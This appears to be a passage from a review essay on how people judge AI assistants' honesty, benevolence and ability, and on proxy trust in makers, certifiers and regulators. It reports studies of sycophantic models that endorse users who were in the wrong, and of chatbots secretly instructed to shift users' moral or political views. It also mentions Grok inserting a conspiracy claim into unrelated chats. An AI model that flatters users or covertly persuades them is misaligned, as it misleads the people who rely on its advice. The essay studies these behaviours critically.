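Lerman and Dover explain their result as a halo effect, in which a good or bad general impression of someone affects judgements of their particular qualities. The loan case fits this explanation well. On a five-point scale, participants rated the friend's integrity only half a point higher when the friend was described as having high rather than low integrity. For benevolence, the difference was 1.7 points. Participants may have judged the friend's integrity largely from how kind the friend seemed.

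A single overall impression would not explain why people often judge ability separately. The friend's competence was only weakly related to either moral quality. People may instead form one impression of someone's intentions and another of their ability. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a well-known theory of this kind from social psychology, in which warmth is a person's perceived intentions and competence is their capacity to carry them out. Honesty and benevolence both concern intentions, so both would affect how warm someone seems.

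Some of the merging may also be sensible. Good will reduces the motive to deceive, so evidence of benevolence is some evidence of honesty. But it is a mistake to keep inferring one quality from the other after getting direct evidence about each, and Lerman and Dover's participants seem to have made this mistake to some extent.

People may also merge the two qualities because they lack evidence about either. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues read that a fictional chatbot was good at language tasks and came from a particular country. The description didn't say how truthful it was or whom it served, so they had no grounds for rating its honesty and benevolence differently. People in the Reddit experiment had at least seen an assistant's work, but only once. Lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lerman and Dover gave participants separate information about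 each quality, and the participants still merged them.

A stronger test would use behaviour instead of descriptions. Researchers could let people use one assistant that told them unwelcome truths but openly favoured its maker's products, and another that told comforting lies that harmed its maker's interests. If people rated each assistant about equally on honesty and benevolence even after learning what it had done, a halo effect would be the likely reason.

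Poorly worded statements can also create a correlation between honesty and benevolence ratings. Liu and colleagues measured benevolence partly with the statement that the chatbot "is likely sincerely concerned about addressing the problems of human users". Someone who doubts a chatbot's sincerity could reject this for the same reason they reject a statement about honesty. In Lerman and Dover's questionnaire, a benevolence statement about not knowingly harming others is close in meaning to an integrity statement about trying to be fair to them. Even the language models' ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated, which may partly reflect such overlaps.

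Differences in wording and evidence could plausibly explain much of the gap between 0.966 and 0.62. They are less likely to remove the correlation, because people also strongly merge honesty and benevolence when they judge a manager or a babysitter.

### When the question does not fit

A person who thinks that machines can't care about anyone has no good way to rate the statement "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind" from 1 to 7. They might choose 1 because they think the statement is false, or 4 because they have no opinion. If they also think that machines can't be honest or dishonest, they will probably choose the same number for a statement about honesty.

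A few such people can create a large correlation. Suppose 90 per cent of respondents judge an assistant's honesty and benevolence independently, with an average rating of 5 and a standard deviation of one point for each. The other 10 per cent think moral words don't apply to machines and answer 1 to everything. The correlation across the whole group is then about 0.62, the same as in the Reddit experiment, even though everyone who made a moral judgement rated the two qualities independently. If 30 per cent think moral words don't apply, the correlation rises to 0.83. This example is invented, and the effect is much smaller if the doubters choose the midpoint, but it shows that a high correlation can come from disagreement about whether the questions make sense.

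Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, that deals with this problem. Respondents rate how well words describe a robot or other system, from 0 to 7, or tick a box for "does not fit". The box lets them distinguish an insincere system from one that is neither sincere nor insincere. Words such as "reliable" and "capable" measure performance trust, and words such as "sincere" and "ethical" measure moral trust. A later version measures benevolence separately.

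The box also changes what an average means. Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate an assistant's sincerity at 5 and the other 40 think the word doesn't apply. If those 40 tick the box and the researcher leaves them out, the average is 5. If they have to give a number and choose 0, it is 3. A high score for moral trust could come from a minority willing to apply moral words to a machine, and readers can't tell unless the researcher also reports how many people ticked the box.

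If many people ticked "does not fit" for kindness but few did for sincerity, they would be telling the two qualities apart before rating either. They would think a machine can be honest or dishonest with them, but not that it can wish them well.

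## What do people infer from the way an AI system talks?

People who think a machine can be honest or benevolent still have to decide whether a particular one is, and most of their evidence is the way it talks. The insurance buyer's assistant is friendly, tells her that the policy she was leaning towards is a sensible choice, and begins its advice with "to be completely honest". All three habits could raise her opinion of it. But they help her judge the assistant only if they tend to go with honesty or benevolence, and a developer can give an assistant any of them by adding a few lines to its instructions.

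Researchers usually study these cues by instructing one language model to talk in different ways and comparing what people think of it.

### Warmth

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 people, whose average age was 21, and a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. The exchanges were about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal levels, in every combination.

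Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust in the chatbot by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in competence raised it by 2.3. Nearly all the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so people did not trust an effusive chatbot measurably more than a pleasant one. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, raising it by 1.3 points, while competence had no clear effect.

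The comparison may understate how much warmth matters in ordinary use. People could easily spot a chatbot that was instructed to be incompetent. But the assistants they choose between are mostly competent, so tone is one of the more noticeable differences.

The other participants talked to a chatbot that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood what they were feeling, but did not detectably change when it expressed the feeling as its own. The buyer might trust an assistant more if it shows that it understands why a damp cellar worries her, but not if it says it is worried too.

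Kadambi and colleagues asked about trust in general, so their result doesn't show whether warmth made the chatbot seem more honest or more benevolent. Tone may affect moral impressions less than it affects liking. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which people rated a chatbot after it answered a moral dilemma. The chatbot's conversational style alone did not strongly affect whether they saw it as a moral agent or as capable of moral emotions.

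People sometimes have better grounds for thinking a system warm. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) found that people see AI systems as warmer when the systems pursue interests aligned with human ones. The insurance buyer could soundly judge her assistant this way if she knew whose interests it pursued. She doesn't, so she has to infer those interests from its warm manner instead.

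Kadambi and colleagues' experiment does not justify that inference. The warmest and coldest chatbots were the same model with different instructions, and neither had more good will than the other. Outside the laboratory, warmth could even be a bad sign. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to flatter. If so, a buyer who picks the friendliest assistant may get one that is less likely to tell her about the flood exclusion.

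Researchers have studied benevolence less than how kind a system sounds. *The Effect of AI Benevolence on Humans' Trust and Use* (2025) notes that earlier studies of trust and adoption focused on ability and integrity, and it studies benevolence using an AI assistant in a video game. A game suits the question because an assistant can give something up to help a player, whereas a chatbot in a short conversation can do little more than sound willing to.

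### Professed honesty

An assistant that says "I'll be honest with you" gives no evidence of honesty, since a dishonest one can say the same thing just as easily. Admitting a specific weakness is more useful. If the assistant says it is only 60 per cent sure an insurance policy covers burst pipes, the buyer knows which clause to read.

In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of candid explanation on 160 people. Participants estimated the calories in photographed dishes over 15 rounds. In each round, they picked one of four calorie counts, saw an AI assistant's pick and its explanation, and said whether they thought the assistant could do better than them. They then chose whose answer to submit, winning ten points if it was right and losing ten if it was wrong.

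One group received explanations that stressed honesty about the assistant's capabilities and confidence. A second group's explanations stressed transparency about how it reached its decision, and a third's stressed fairness, which meant being open about possible biases in the data or the algorithm. A fourth group served as a baseline. Everyone saw the assistant's right and wrong answers in the same order, and it was right in 11 of the 15 rounds.

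The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a participant believed in the better of the two estimators in that round and acted on that belief. The table gives the percentage of rounds in each category.

| Explanations stressed | Appropriate trust | Too little trust | Too much trust | Choice contradicted stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 42 | 12 | 5 | 41 |
| Honesty | 43 | 16 | 5 | 35 |
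| Transparency | 41 | 15 | 7 | 37 |
| Fairness | 55 | 9 | 9 | 28 |

Honest-sounding explanations were the best at building people's trust and restoring it after a mistake. But people who received them trusted appropriately barely more often than the baseline group. An assistant that talks about its limits can therefore become more trusted without its users getting better at knowing when to trust it.

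Explanations about bias helped people judge the assistant but did not make them more cautious. People given the explanations trusted the assistant too much in 9 per cent of rounds, compared with 5 per cent in the baseline group, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the baseline group because they underrated the assistant less often and acted more consistently on their beliefs.

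Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether talk associated with integrity helps people judge an assistant's ability, so "appropriate" trust meant trust that matched how well the assistant judged calories. Their assistant concealed nothing. They would have needed a second assistant that used the same candid phrases while concealing something to test whether such talk goes with honesty, and participants might well have trusted it just as much.

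### Agreement

An assistant can sound warm or claim to be honest without changing its advice, but agreeing with the user is part of the advice. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic assistant fails the user on honesty, benevolence or both. Users can't recognise sycophancy from agreement alone, because an assistant should agree with them when they are right.

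Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. Across the whole study, they endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

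This makes a model's support worth little. Suppose a man thinks it equally likely that he was right or wrong in a quarrel, and that a model always supports people who were right. If it also supports 51 per cent of those who were wrong, its support should raise his confidence only to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.51) ≈ 0.66

A friend who sided with him only when he deserved it would settle the matter. The models date from before September 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but the man can't work out the figure for his own assistant from one conversation.

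Cheng and colleagues then tested how people respond. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of one of four such posts and read a reply. Half the replies told them they had done nothing wrong, and the other half agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round live chat with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

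People who had the flattering chats felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at two points and one and a half points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

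Participants also preferred the flattering system. In the live chats, it scored 9 per cent higher on moral trust and 8 per cent higher on performance trust, and people rated their chance of using it again 13 per cent higher. For the imagined disputes, both trust scores were 6 per cent higher. The researchers measured trust with Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, whose moral half covers truthfulness and genuineness as well as good will. The moral trust score therefore combines honesty and benevolence, and doesn't separate flattery's effect on each. Taking someone's side in a quarrel is no sign of skill, yet performance trust rose almost as much as moral trust, so the good impression seems to have extended to the system's ability.

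In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at how participants described the models in their own words. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", or praised it for an honest assessment, and such remarks were about as common for the critical model. Neither model deserved them in the live chats, because the researchers had fixed both verdicts before the chats began. Participants apparently could not tell, or did not ask, whether the model would have reached a different verdict on a different story.

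The version in *Science* adds an experiment with 801 people, which brings the total to 2,405. The new participants read the same kinds of replies, all written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They felt more in the right and less inclined to repair the relationship, so flattery seems to be more persuasive when the adviser has a reputation for neutrality.

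Friendly wording reduced flattery's advantage in moral trust, which suggests that a critic can regain some trust by being friendly. The wording did not change how much the replies swayed people.

### Does flattery earn trust, or does criticism lose it?

Cheng and colleagues compared a model that told people they were right with one that told them they were wrong. The gap in trust could mean that people trust a flatterer more than an ordinary adviser, that they trust a critic less, or both. In the live chats, the critic condemned everyone, including people who had behaved well, so trusting it less would have been reasonable.

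The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found one hard to create because people often took a neutral reply as quiet approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Three had instructions for a persona: an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. The fourth was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions. A simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective persona ended up with 82 per cent of its answers right, the ordinary assistant with 60, the mildly sycophantic persona with 45 and the strongly sycophantic one with 9. On neutral questions without pressure, all four did about equally well.

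Another 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona's trustworthiness 3.7 and the ordinary assistant's 4.3. They also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying to talk to than any of the others. The two flattering personas did not score significantly higher than the ordinary assistant on any of these measures.

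Disagreement therefore seems to reduce users' trust in an assistant, while extra flattery adds little. With only about 50 people for each persona, the study could have missed a small gain. There was also little room for one, because the ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated opinions between 72 and 80 per cent of the time on three standard tests. An assistant that ignored those opinions would agree about 50 per cent of the time.

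This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results, although the two studies label their models differently. Cheng and colleagues had checked that their flattering model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. The model they called sycophantic was therefore close to the one Naveed and Fain called ordinary, and both studies found that people trusted that kind of model more than a franker one. Everyday assistants may already agree with users often enough to gain all the trust that agreement can bring.

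Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on other questions, so participants in the policy discussions could not see which persona was more accurate and did not knowingly choose the less accurate one. The researchers also can't tell whether the objective persona lost trust because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed, since its instructions affected both. If the manner was the cause, a developer could make the persona less brusque without making it less accurate.

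People came away less confident in their opinion after 14 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 4 per cent of those with the ordinary assistant, although the evidence for this difference was weaker once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Less confidence would be an improvement for some people, but the objective persona's frank advice also lost it goodwill in the discussions. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from one of the personas on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever persona they had. However, the emails were simple ones about wrongly delivered headphones and noisy neighbours.

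### Warnings about flattery

Some proposed laws in the United States would require warning labels on chatbots, on the assumption that people trust a flatterer because they don't realise it is one, and that telling them would help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026) tested three labels with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with the flattering version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, another saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a banner that added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner also said that this harms relationships and well-being.

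The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Both warnings about flattery lowered moral trust, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. A shift of 0.18 is small. It means that about 57 per cent of people who saw no label would give a higher rating than the average person who saw the warning. Performance trust and perceived objectivity fell by 0.11.

The warnings had no reliable effect on what people concluded about their own conflict. People who saw a warning felt about as much in the right, and were about as willing to apologise, as people who saw no label.

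The title draws a somewhat firmer contrast between perceptions and influence than the data support. The warnings reduced participants' sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the reduction in performance trust. The results were also compatible with reductions of up to about 0.2, larger than the 0.15 that the researchers had named in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The researchers could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations in willingness to make amends for the longer warning but not for the shorter one. A warning may therefore weaken flattery's influence a little, but it clearly doesn't remove it.

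A user might believe the warning and still be misled. The banner warns that the chatbot may support people who are wrong, but users can't tell from it whether they are among them. A man who already suspects that his sister started the quarrel will probably think he isn't. Ibrahim and colleagues mention research showing that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves.

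The warning also doesn't change the chatbot's replies. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who learns that the chatbot is biased can discount its verdict, but he still hasn't heard the other person's side and still remembers the arguments for his own. The warning labels didn't change how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared about them, either. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through this feeling, while a warning affects their considered opinion of the system.

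### Low trust as protection

Several experiments suggest that much of the influence of advice does not depend on trust in the adviser. If so, low trust ratings do not show that people are safe from being influenced.

In the experiment Cheng and colleagues added, people who thought an AI had written the reply gave it about 1.1 points less moral trust on a 0-to-7 scale than people who thought a person had written it. The flattery swayed both groups about equally. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study of moral advice that found the same pattern.

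Mood may be one of the other routes. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, and felt worse after talking to them, yet they tended to give more. This evidence is weaker because the chatbots' personalities as a whole had no effect on donations. Trust in the chatbot still mattered, since it helped to predict how much people gave.

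In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the people a warning label was meant to protect ended up almost as sure of themselves as everyone else. A maker or legislator who judged the label by its effect on trust would still conclude that it worked. Some people might have been worse off than with no label, if seeing it made them think they had already allowed for the bias. A fairer test would measure what people decide after the conversation and whether better advice would have changed their decision.

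Lower trust can still protect people later if it leads them to stop using the chatbot, because they then receive no more flattery from it. People who saw the warnings said they were slightly less likely to return, by between 0.11 and 0.15 standard deviations. Lower trust helps less if someone keeps using the chatbot, and the insurance buyer may have good reason to keep using an assistant she distrusts on this subject if it is excellent at everything else.

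### Influence on moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied people who had no warning that a chatbot would try to change their views. The 53 participants in Hong Kong rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed half of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed the other half with a chatbot that kept the conversation neutral and non-moral.

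For acts people had first judged mildly, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were at 4.7 two weeks later. For acts they had judged harshly, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the cases they had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

Some ratings would move towards the middle anyway, because an unusually high or low rating is often partly a slip that the person corrects next time. The neutral cases are a poor check on this because their average rating started at about 5.5, which was not extreme. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the study is small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for stricter judgements.

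Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. The ratings can't establish that, because a person may notice that a chatbot is arguing for something, enjoy the argument and like the chatbot just as much. The ratings do show that how much participants liked a chatbot was no guide to what it was doing or whether it was safe to talk to.

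### Covert persuasion in everyday use

An experiment that asks people to discuss a moral question with a chatbot gives the chatbot an opportunity to persuade them that it may seldom have otherwise. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed. A chatbot meant to persuade people less conspicuously would have to wait until a relevant subject came up.

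Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried this on a large scale by building a chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it. In the first month, while participants got used to the service, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only in passing and only when the subject fitted naturally. A second AI model checked its insertions, and the system deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

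The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants used an unaltered chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation 21 per cent.

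Many people in the secret group never encountered the campaign, so the small effect doesn't mean that people saw through it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The share rose to 60 per cent after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service. If the whole effect came from these people, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. But people in the open conversation had received a sustained argument rather than a few passing remarks.

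Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could have much effect only by persuading people openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. This is reassuring about politics, which most people rarely raise with a chatbot, but less so about subjects that users bring up themselves.

Another of their experiments is closer to that situation. During the first month, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to weigh its advantages and disadvantages evenly. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot did not have to steer the conversation towards social media, because that was already the assigned topic.

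### Advertising inside an answer

The insurance buyer also raises the subject herself, so an assistant trying to favour one policy would not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. She would read its reply closely because she means to act on it.

Teng and colleagues point to a growing movement to put advertising into chatbots, including ChatGPT. An advertisement written into an answer is harder to separate from the advice than a banner beside it, which users can easily recognise and ignore. It can take the form of a recommendation, with reasons, in the same friendly voice as the rest of the answer. For example, an assistant can explain what an insurance excess is and then why one insurer's is the best, without changing its tone.

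The experiments on moral judgements, basic income and social media make such influence plausible, but they don't measure it. A buyer has money at stake and years of practice distrusting salespeople, so she might resist a sales pitch more than an argument about the manager's relative. But she may also be easier to sway, because most people have opinions about nepotism and few have any about flood exclusions. A direct test would randomly assign buyers to an assistant that favours a sponsor or one that doesn't, and record which policies they choose, whether they notice any favouritism and how much they trust the assistant.

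Such a test should include a group that sees a notice that the recommendation is paid for. If product advice affects people as advice about quarrels does, the notice could lower a buyer's opinion of the assistant without stopping her from buying the sponsor's policy.

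## How does trust in a maker or institution stand in for knowledge of the system?

A notice that a sponsor had paid for the recommendation would make the insurance buyer think about the company behind the assistant. She may already have an opinion of that company, of the bank whose app offers the assistant, or of the officials whose job is to supervise both. People often form such opinions before they know anything about the system itself, and they can then rely on proxy trust, which is trust in a system based on trust in a party behind it.

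### Trust between strangers

People trust strangers more at first than many theorists expected. These theorists thought people would start with very little trust and gain more as they got to know each other. In 1995 the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave people dollars that they could pass to a second person, and many passed money on even though they had no reason to expect anything in return.

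The management scholar Harrison McKnight and two colleagues proposed an explanation in 1998. Someone with no first-hand knowledge of another party can still draw on other things:

- *Disposition*: the person's own propensity to trust.
- *Categories and reputation*: beliefs about the group the other party belongs to, and what others say about that party.
- *Institutional safeguards*: contracts, guarantees and laws that make it less dangerous to trust anyone in that setting.

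The buyer can use all of these before she types anything to the assistant. She may be a trusting person, she may have heard good things about the company, and she may assume that the law prevents dishonest insurance advice.

In *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (2004), McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury tested these ideas on a legal advice website. They measured people's trust in the business before they visited the site, when they had only second-hand information about it, and again afterwards. People who were trusting by disposition or believed the web was generally safe trusted the business more at both stages. Advertising the firm's good reputation also raised trust. Seals from a privacy organisation and a professional association had no significant effect, although the researchers had made them easy to notice.

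Once people had seen the site, its perceived quality became the main influence on their trust, and disposition and advertising mattered less. The researchers linked perceived quality to features such as easy navigation and a professional appearance, so a visitor who had explored the site knew more about its design but perhaps no more about whether its legal advice was sound. A pleasant conversation with an AI assistant could similarly displace the buyer's opinion of its maker as a basis for trust.

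People can also base their initial trust in an unknown party on its relationship with something they already trust, such as a well-known organisation. Stewart and Zhang (2002) call this trust transfer in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*. In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, Stewart (2003) found that a link from a trusted website to an unfamiliar one made the two organisations seem more closely connected, and that people who saw a closer connection trusted the unfamiliar one more. Stewart also found that people were more willing to buy from a website that showed a picture of a building, which associated it with ordinary shops.

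Trust transfer depends on the connection that customers perceive. A customer who finds an assistant in her bank's app may trust it as she trusts the bank, even if the bank only rents space in the app to the assistant's provider.

### How assessments pass between people

Schlicker and colleagues' checklist, described earlier, covers one person judging one system. The second half of their model covers cases where that person's conclusion becomes evidence for someone else. In their terms, a primary cue is a sign that comes directly from the system, such as a test result. A secondary cue comes from another person's assessment of the system, such as a certificate, a colleague's recommendation or a customer review.

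For example, the developers of an insurance assistant test it and publish its accuracy. A certifier runs its own tests, reads the developers' figures and awards a label. The bank's managers see the label, add the assistant to the app and praise it in an advertisement that the buyer reads. Schlicker and colleagues describe these people as a network because information also flows in other directions. Users advise each other, and a bug report can lower the developers' opinion of their own system.

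Secondary cues save users work, since few could understand a system's technical documentation and fewer would want to read it before buying home insurance. But each assessment can introduce errors. Someone may lie, as Volkswagen did about its cars' emissions. A colleague may recommend a system without knowing much about it. Developers may report a single performance figure for brevity, or withhold others to protect their intellectual property, so the certifier can't consider the missing figures.

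People who are honest and well informed may still judge a system by different standards. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that an organisation deciding whether to adopt a system will consider it trustworthy if it expects the system to, for instance, raise profits or lower costs. The bank's managers could sincerely call the assistant trustworthy because customers like it and it sells a lot of insurance. The buyer wants to know whether it serves her interests, and she may not realise that the managers meant something else.

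She also has to decide whether to trust this particular recommendation, which nobody further up the chain has decided for her. A label may be based on tests in which the assistant was right 95 per cent of the time, but she needs to know whether this recommendation is one of the 5 per cent it gets wrong.

### Which party stands in?

People may trust a party other than the assistant's maker. The parties they might trust differ in what they can know about the assistant.

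| Stand-in | How the buyer might reason | What that party can know |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A company that cares about its users will build an assistant that serves them | How it trained the assistant and who pays it |
| Deploying organisation, such as a bank | My bank wouldn't offer me a bad adviser | Its contract with the maker, its own instructions to the assistant and its customers' complaints |
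| Regulator | Somebody would have stopped them if this were a swindle | What companies must report and what investigations uncover |
| Certifier | Experts have examined it | Results on the tests in its standard |
| Country of origin | Companies from there share my values, or answer to a government I distrust | Nothing about this particular assistant |
| Other users | They would have complained | What they noticed in their own conversations |

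The buyer may also judge the assistant by the wrong company. Suppose her bank's assistant runs on a language model from a famous AI company that she believes has good intentions. If the bank collects the commission and wrote the instructions about which policies to favour, she can infer little about the advice from the AI company's intentions. She would do better to ask whether she trusts the bank.

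### A formula for proxy trust

The rules of probability show how far an opinion of the maker should affect an opinion of the system. The buyer's belief that the assistant is benevolent should be

P(benevolent if the maker means well) × P(the maker means well) + P(benevolent if it doesn't) × P(it doesn't)

Suppose she thinks that a well-meaning maker has a 90 per cent chance of producing a benevolent assistant, allowing for mistakes in training. She gives any other maker a 30 per cent chance, since a company that cares only about profit may still find that good service pays. If she is 80 per cent sure that this maker means well, her belief in the assistant should be

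0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

If a newspaper investigation then lowers her belief in the maker to 40 per cent, it should be

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54

Her belief in the maker has fallen by 40 points and her belief in the assistant by 24, which is 0.6 times as much. The 0.6 is the difference between the two conditional probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3. Her opinion of the maker is informative about the assistant only to the extent that these probabilities differ. If she gave both kinds of maker a 70 per cent chance of producing a benevolent assistant, she should be 70 per cent confident in the assistant whatever the newspapers wrote about the company.

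A buyer learns less about an assistant when the chain of trust is longer. Suppose she has never heard of the maker, but the assistant has a certificate. She thinks that 80 per cent of the makers approved by a rigorous certifier mean well, compared with 50 per cent of those approved by a lax one. If her confidence that this certifier is rigorous rises from 20 to 80 per cent, her belief in the maker should rise from 56 to 74 per cent, and her belief in the assistant from 64 to 74 per cent. A 60-point change in her confidence in the certifier therefore changes her belief in the assistant by only about 11 points. This assumes that the certifier looked only at the company; one that had tested the assistant itself could tell her more.

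Evidence can also travel back from the system to the maker. If the buyer starts out 80 per cent sure of the maker and then discovers that the assistant works for someone else, her belief in the maker should fall to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.36

The 0.22 is her earlier estimate of the chance that the assistant was not benevolent. She has never used the same company's health assistant, but her belief that it is benevolent should then fall from 78 per cent to about 52 per cent.

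Such discoveries are rare, so her opinion of the maker can determine her opinion of the assistant for a long time. Suppose two buyers begin 78 and 54 per cent confident that an assistant is benevolent. With the deception rates used earlier, 100 conversations without a visible problem should raise their confidence only to 81 and 59 per cent. If they had instead begun 78 and 54 per cent confident that it was the good system and not the mediocre one, the run of 20 correct answers would have raised their confidence to 99 and 97 per cent. Experience would bring the buyers close to agreement about the assistant's ability, while they would still disagree about its benevolence almost as much as they did at the start.

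### Trust in the rules around AI

People may trust an assistant without having an opinion of its maker if they believe somebody is making sure it is safe. Knowles and Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that this is the only kind of trust in AI that most of the public can meaningfully have.

They start from the account in which a person judges a system on the four qualities, decides whether to accept the risk, and acts. They argue that the public has trouble at every step. Judging those qualities takes expertise and continued attention, and people often don't know they are dealing with an AI system. Accepting a risk requires understanding what could go wrong. Acting on distrust requires a way to refuse, and someone whose loan application goes through a bank's algorithm may not have one. Even a person who could do all this for one system couldn't do it for the hundreds that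 affect their life.

Sociologists had already studied a similar problem. In complex societies, people can't investigate every doctor or bank they depend on. They trust that a wider system of training, laws and penalties keeps most doctors and banks in line. Knowles and Richards propose that the public relates to AI in the same way, as an institution. They build on Anthony Giddens's theory of social structures to say what such an institution needs:

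- *Signs with an agreed meaning*: a white coat marks a doctor, but no equally familiar sign marks an AI system that has passed a serious examination.
- *Norms that people can see at work*: companies have published many ethical principles, but the public rarely sees anyone penalised for breaking them.
- *Power to enforce the norms*: somebody must be able to inspect a system and order its withdrawal.

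Knowles and Richards thought that the institutions for regulating AI were badly underdeveloped in 2021. They cite the televised hearings in which members of the US Congress questioned Facebook and showed how little they understood the technology. They argue that people who distrust AI may correctly see that nobody is reliably in charge.

Their remedy is documentation that trained auditors can check, together with visible consequences for systems that fail. They are sceptical about explaining AI to the public. People use computers without studying the chips inside, and explaining how an AI system works may make users think they each have to decide whether it is safe. If so, explanations meant to reassure people could reduce their trust.

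Knowles and Richards stress that trust in AI as an institution is different from trust in the companies that make it. A buyer who trusts the regulator can think the maker is greedy and still expect it to disclose a commission, because it would face a fine if it didn't. In the formula, effective rules raise the chance that a maker without good intentions produces an assistant that treats her well. If they raise it from 30 to 70 per cent, her confidence that the assistant will treat her well is 86 per cent when she is 80 per cent sure the maker has good intentions, and 78 per cent when she is only 40 per cent sure. The difference is 8 points, compared with 24 without the rules.

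Annette Baier would not call this trust in the maker, since she did not count relying on people who behave well out of fear as trust. Relying on that fear would also be unwise in cases the rules don't cover. For example, a law on commissions might not prevent a bias towards policies with expensive extras.

The public can't easily assess a regulatory system either, which leaves a gap in the argument. Knowles and Richards answer that people judge institutions by how their representatives act, for example when an official announces the withdrawal of a harmful product. They call this conduct "facework". But an announcement is also a cue, and one striking withdrawal could reassure people about a regulator that misses most other harmful products.

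### Confidence in institutions

Members of the public are now more likely to use AI themselves than when Knowles and Richards described them as subject to AI and not users of it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 66 per cent said they intentionally used AI regularly. Most users of a chatbot know that it is AI and can find out which company offers it, so they are better able to rely on trust in its maker than someone whose bank ran an algorithm without telling them.

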